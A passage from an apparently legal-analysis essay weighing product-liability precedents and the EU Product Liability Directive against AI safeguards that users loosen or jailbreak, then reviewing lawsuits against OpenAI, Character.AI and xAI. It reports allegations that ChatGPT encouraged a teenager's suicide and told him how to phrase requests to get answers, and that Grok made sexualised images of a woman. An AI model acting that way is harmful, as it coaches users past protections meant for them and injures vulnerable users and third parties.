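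A developer might cite *Robinson* when someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. The case would be a poor precedent for a slider, because a customer who moves a slider is using the product as the company designed it. The same court recognised a similar distinction in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard. It let the injured worker's claim continue because a jury might find that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to be used without the guard.

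*Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) concerned optional equipment. A bus company had declined to buy alarms that sound when a bus reverses, because the noise would disturb the neighbours of its parking yard. A reversing bus then hit one of its drivers. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for leaving such equipment optional if three conditions are met:

- The buyer knows the product well and knows that the equipment is available.
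- The product is reasonably safe without the equipment in some normal uses.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it in its own circumstances.

A hospital that loosens a filter so that its staff can discuss injuries could meet all three conditions, because it knows its work and can supervise the people who use the system. A teenager with a chatbot app meets neither the first nor the third. Optional protection makes sense when the buyer has a reason to care about the people at risk. The customer of a nudifier may understand the product perfectly, but the risk falls on a stranger, and the customer buys the product to harm that stranger.

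### Where the comparison breaks down

The maker of a moulding machine may never see it again after it leaves the factory. The provider of a hosted AI service can fix a weakness for every customer at once, so it has less excuse than the machine maker Reed-Prentice for a protection that users keep defeating. An open-weight developer is closer to the machine maker because it can't recall the copies.

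A bypass can also spread faster in an AI model than in machinery. A published jailbreak can work for anyone with an account, whereas the hole in the safety gate endangered only the workers at one machine. Models are also less consistent than mechanical interlocks. A working interlock stops the machine every time, but a model that usually refuses will sometimes comply even if nobody has tampered with it. A court would have to decide how many failures make a design defective, and the EU's "sufficiently" leaves the same question open.

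The EU's *Product Liability Directive* (2024) explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a child's predictable behaviour. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later if it still controls the product, for example through updates. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

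A company can't use its contract to exclude liability to an injured person, so warning customers that they loosen the filter at their own risk wouldn't protect it. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so someone who switched off a protection and was then harmed might receive less. This reduction wouldn't apply to a third party who never touched the setting.

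The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data. A woman who develops depression after someone circulates a fake nude of her could have a claim. If she suffers humiliation and a loss of privacy but no diagnosable illness, she would have to rely on other laws.

### "The user broke the rules"

AI companies have already argued in court that a harmed user was to blame. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Adam was at risk of harming himself, and a protection for such a user has to work even when he no longer wants it.

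In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms of use barred people under 18 from using the product without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had told him how to present his requests so that it could answer them. The family later also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

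If the complaint is accurate, *Robinson* does little to help OpenAI, because the boy typed messages into the product and didn't alter it. The company could also foresee that a distressed teenager would ignore the terms of use. The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and then let the conversation continue. OpenAI's argument is stronger on causation, because a court has to decide whether a different design would have prevented the death, and the company said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT.

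Both accounts were allegations that no court had yet tested. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides and delusions had followed earlier in November.

In a related case that got further, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product, at least for alleged defects in its design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. The defendants agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

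Terms of use can also affect people harmed by someone else's request. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. She argued that Grok was an unreasonably dangerous product. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. The company could make that argument only because she was also a user; someone who had never opened an account would not have agreed to the terms.
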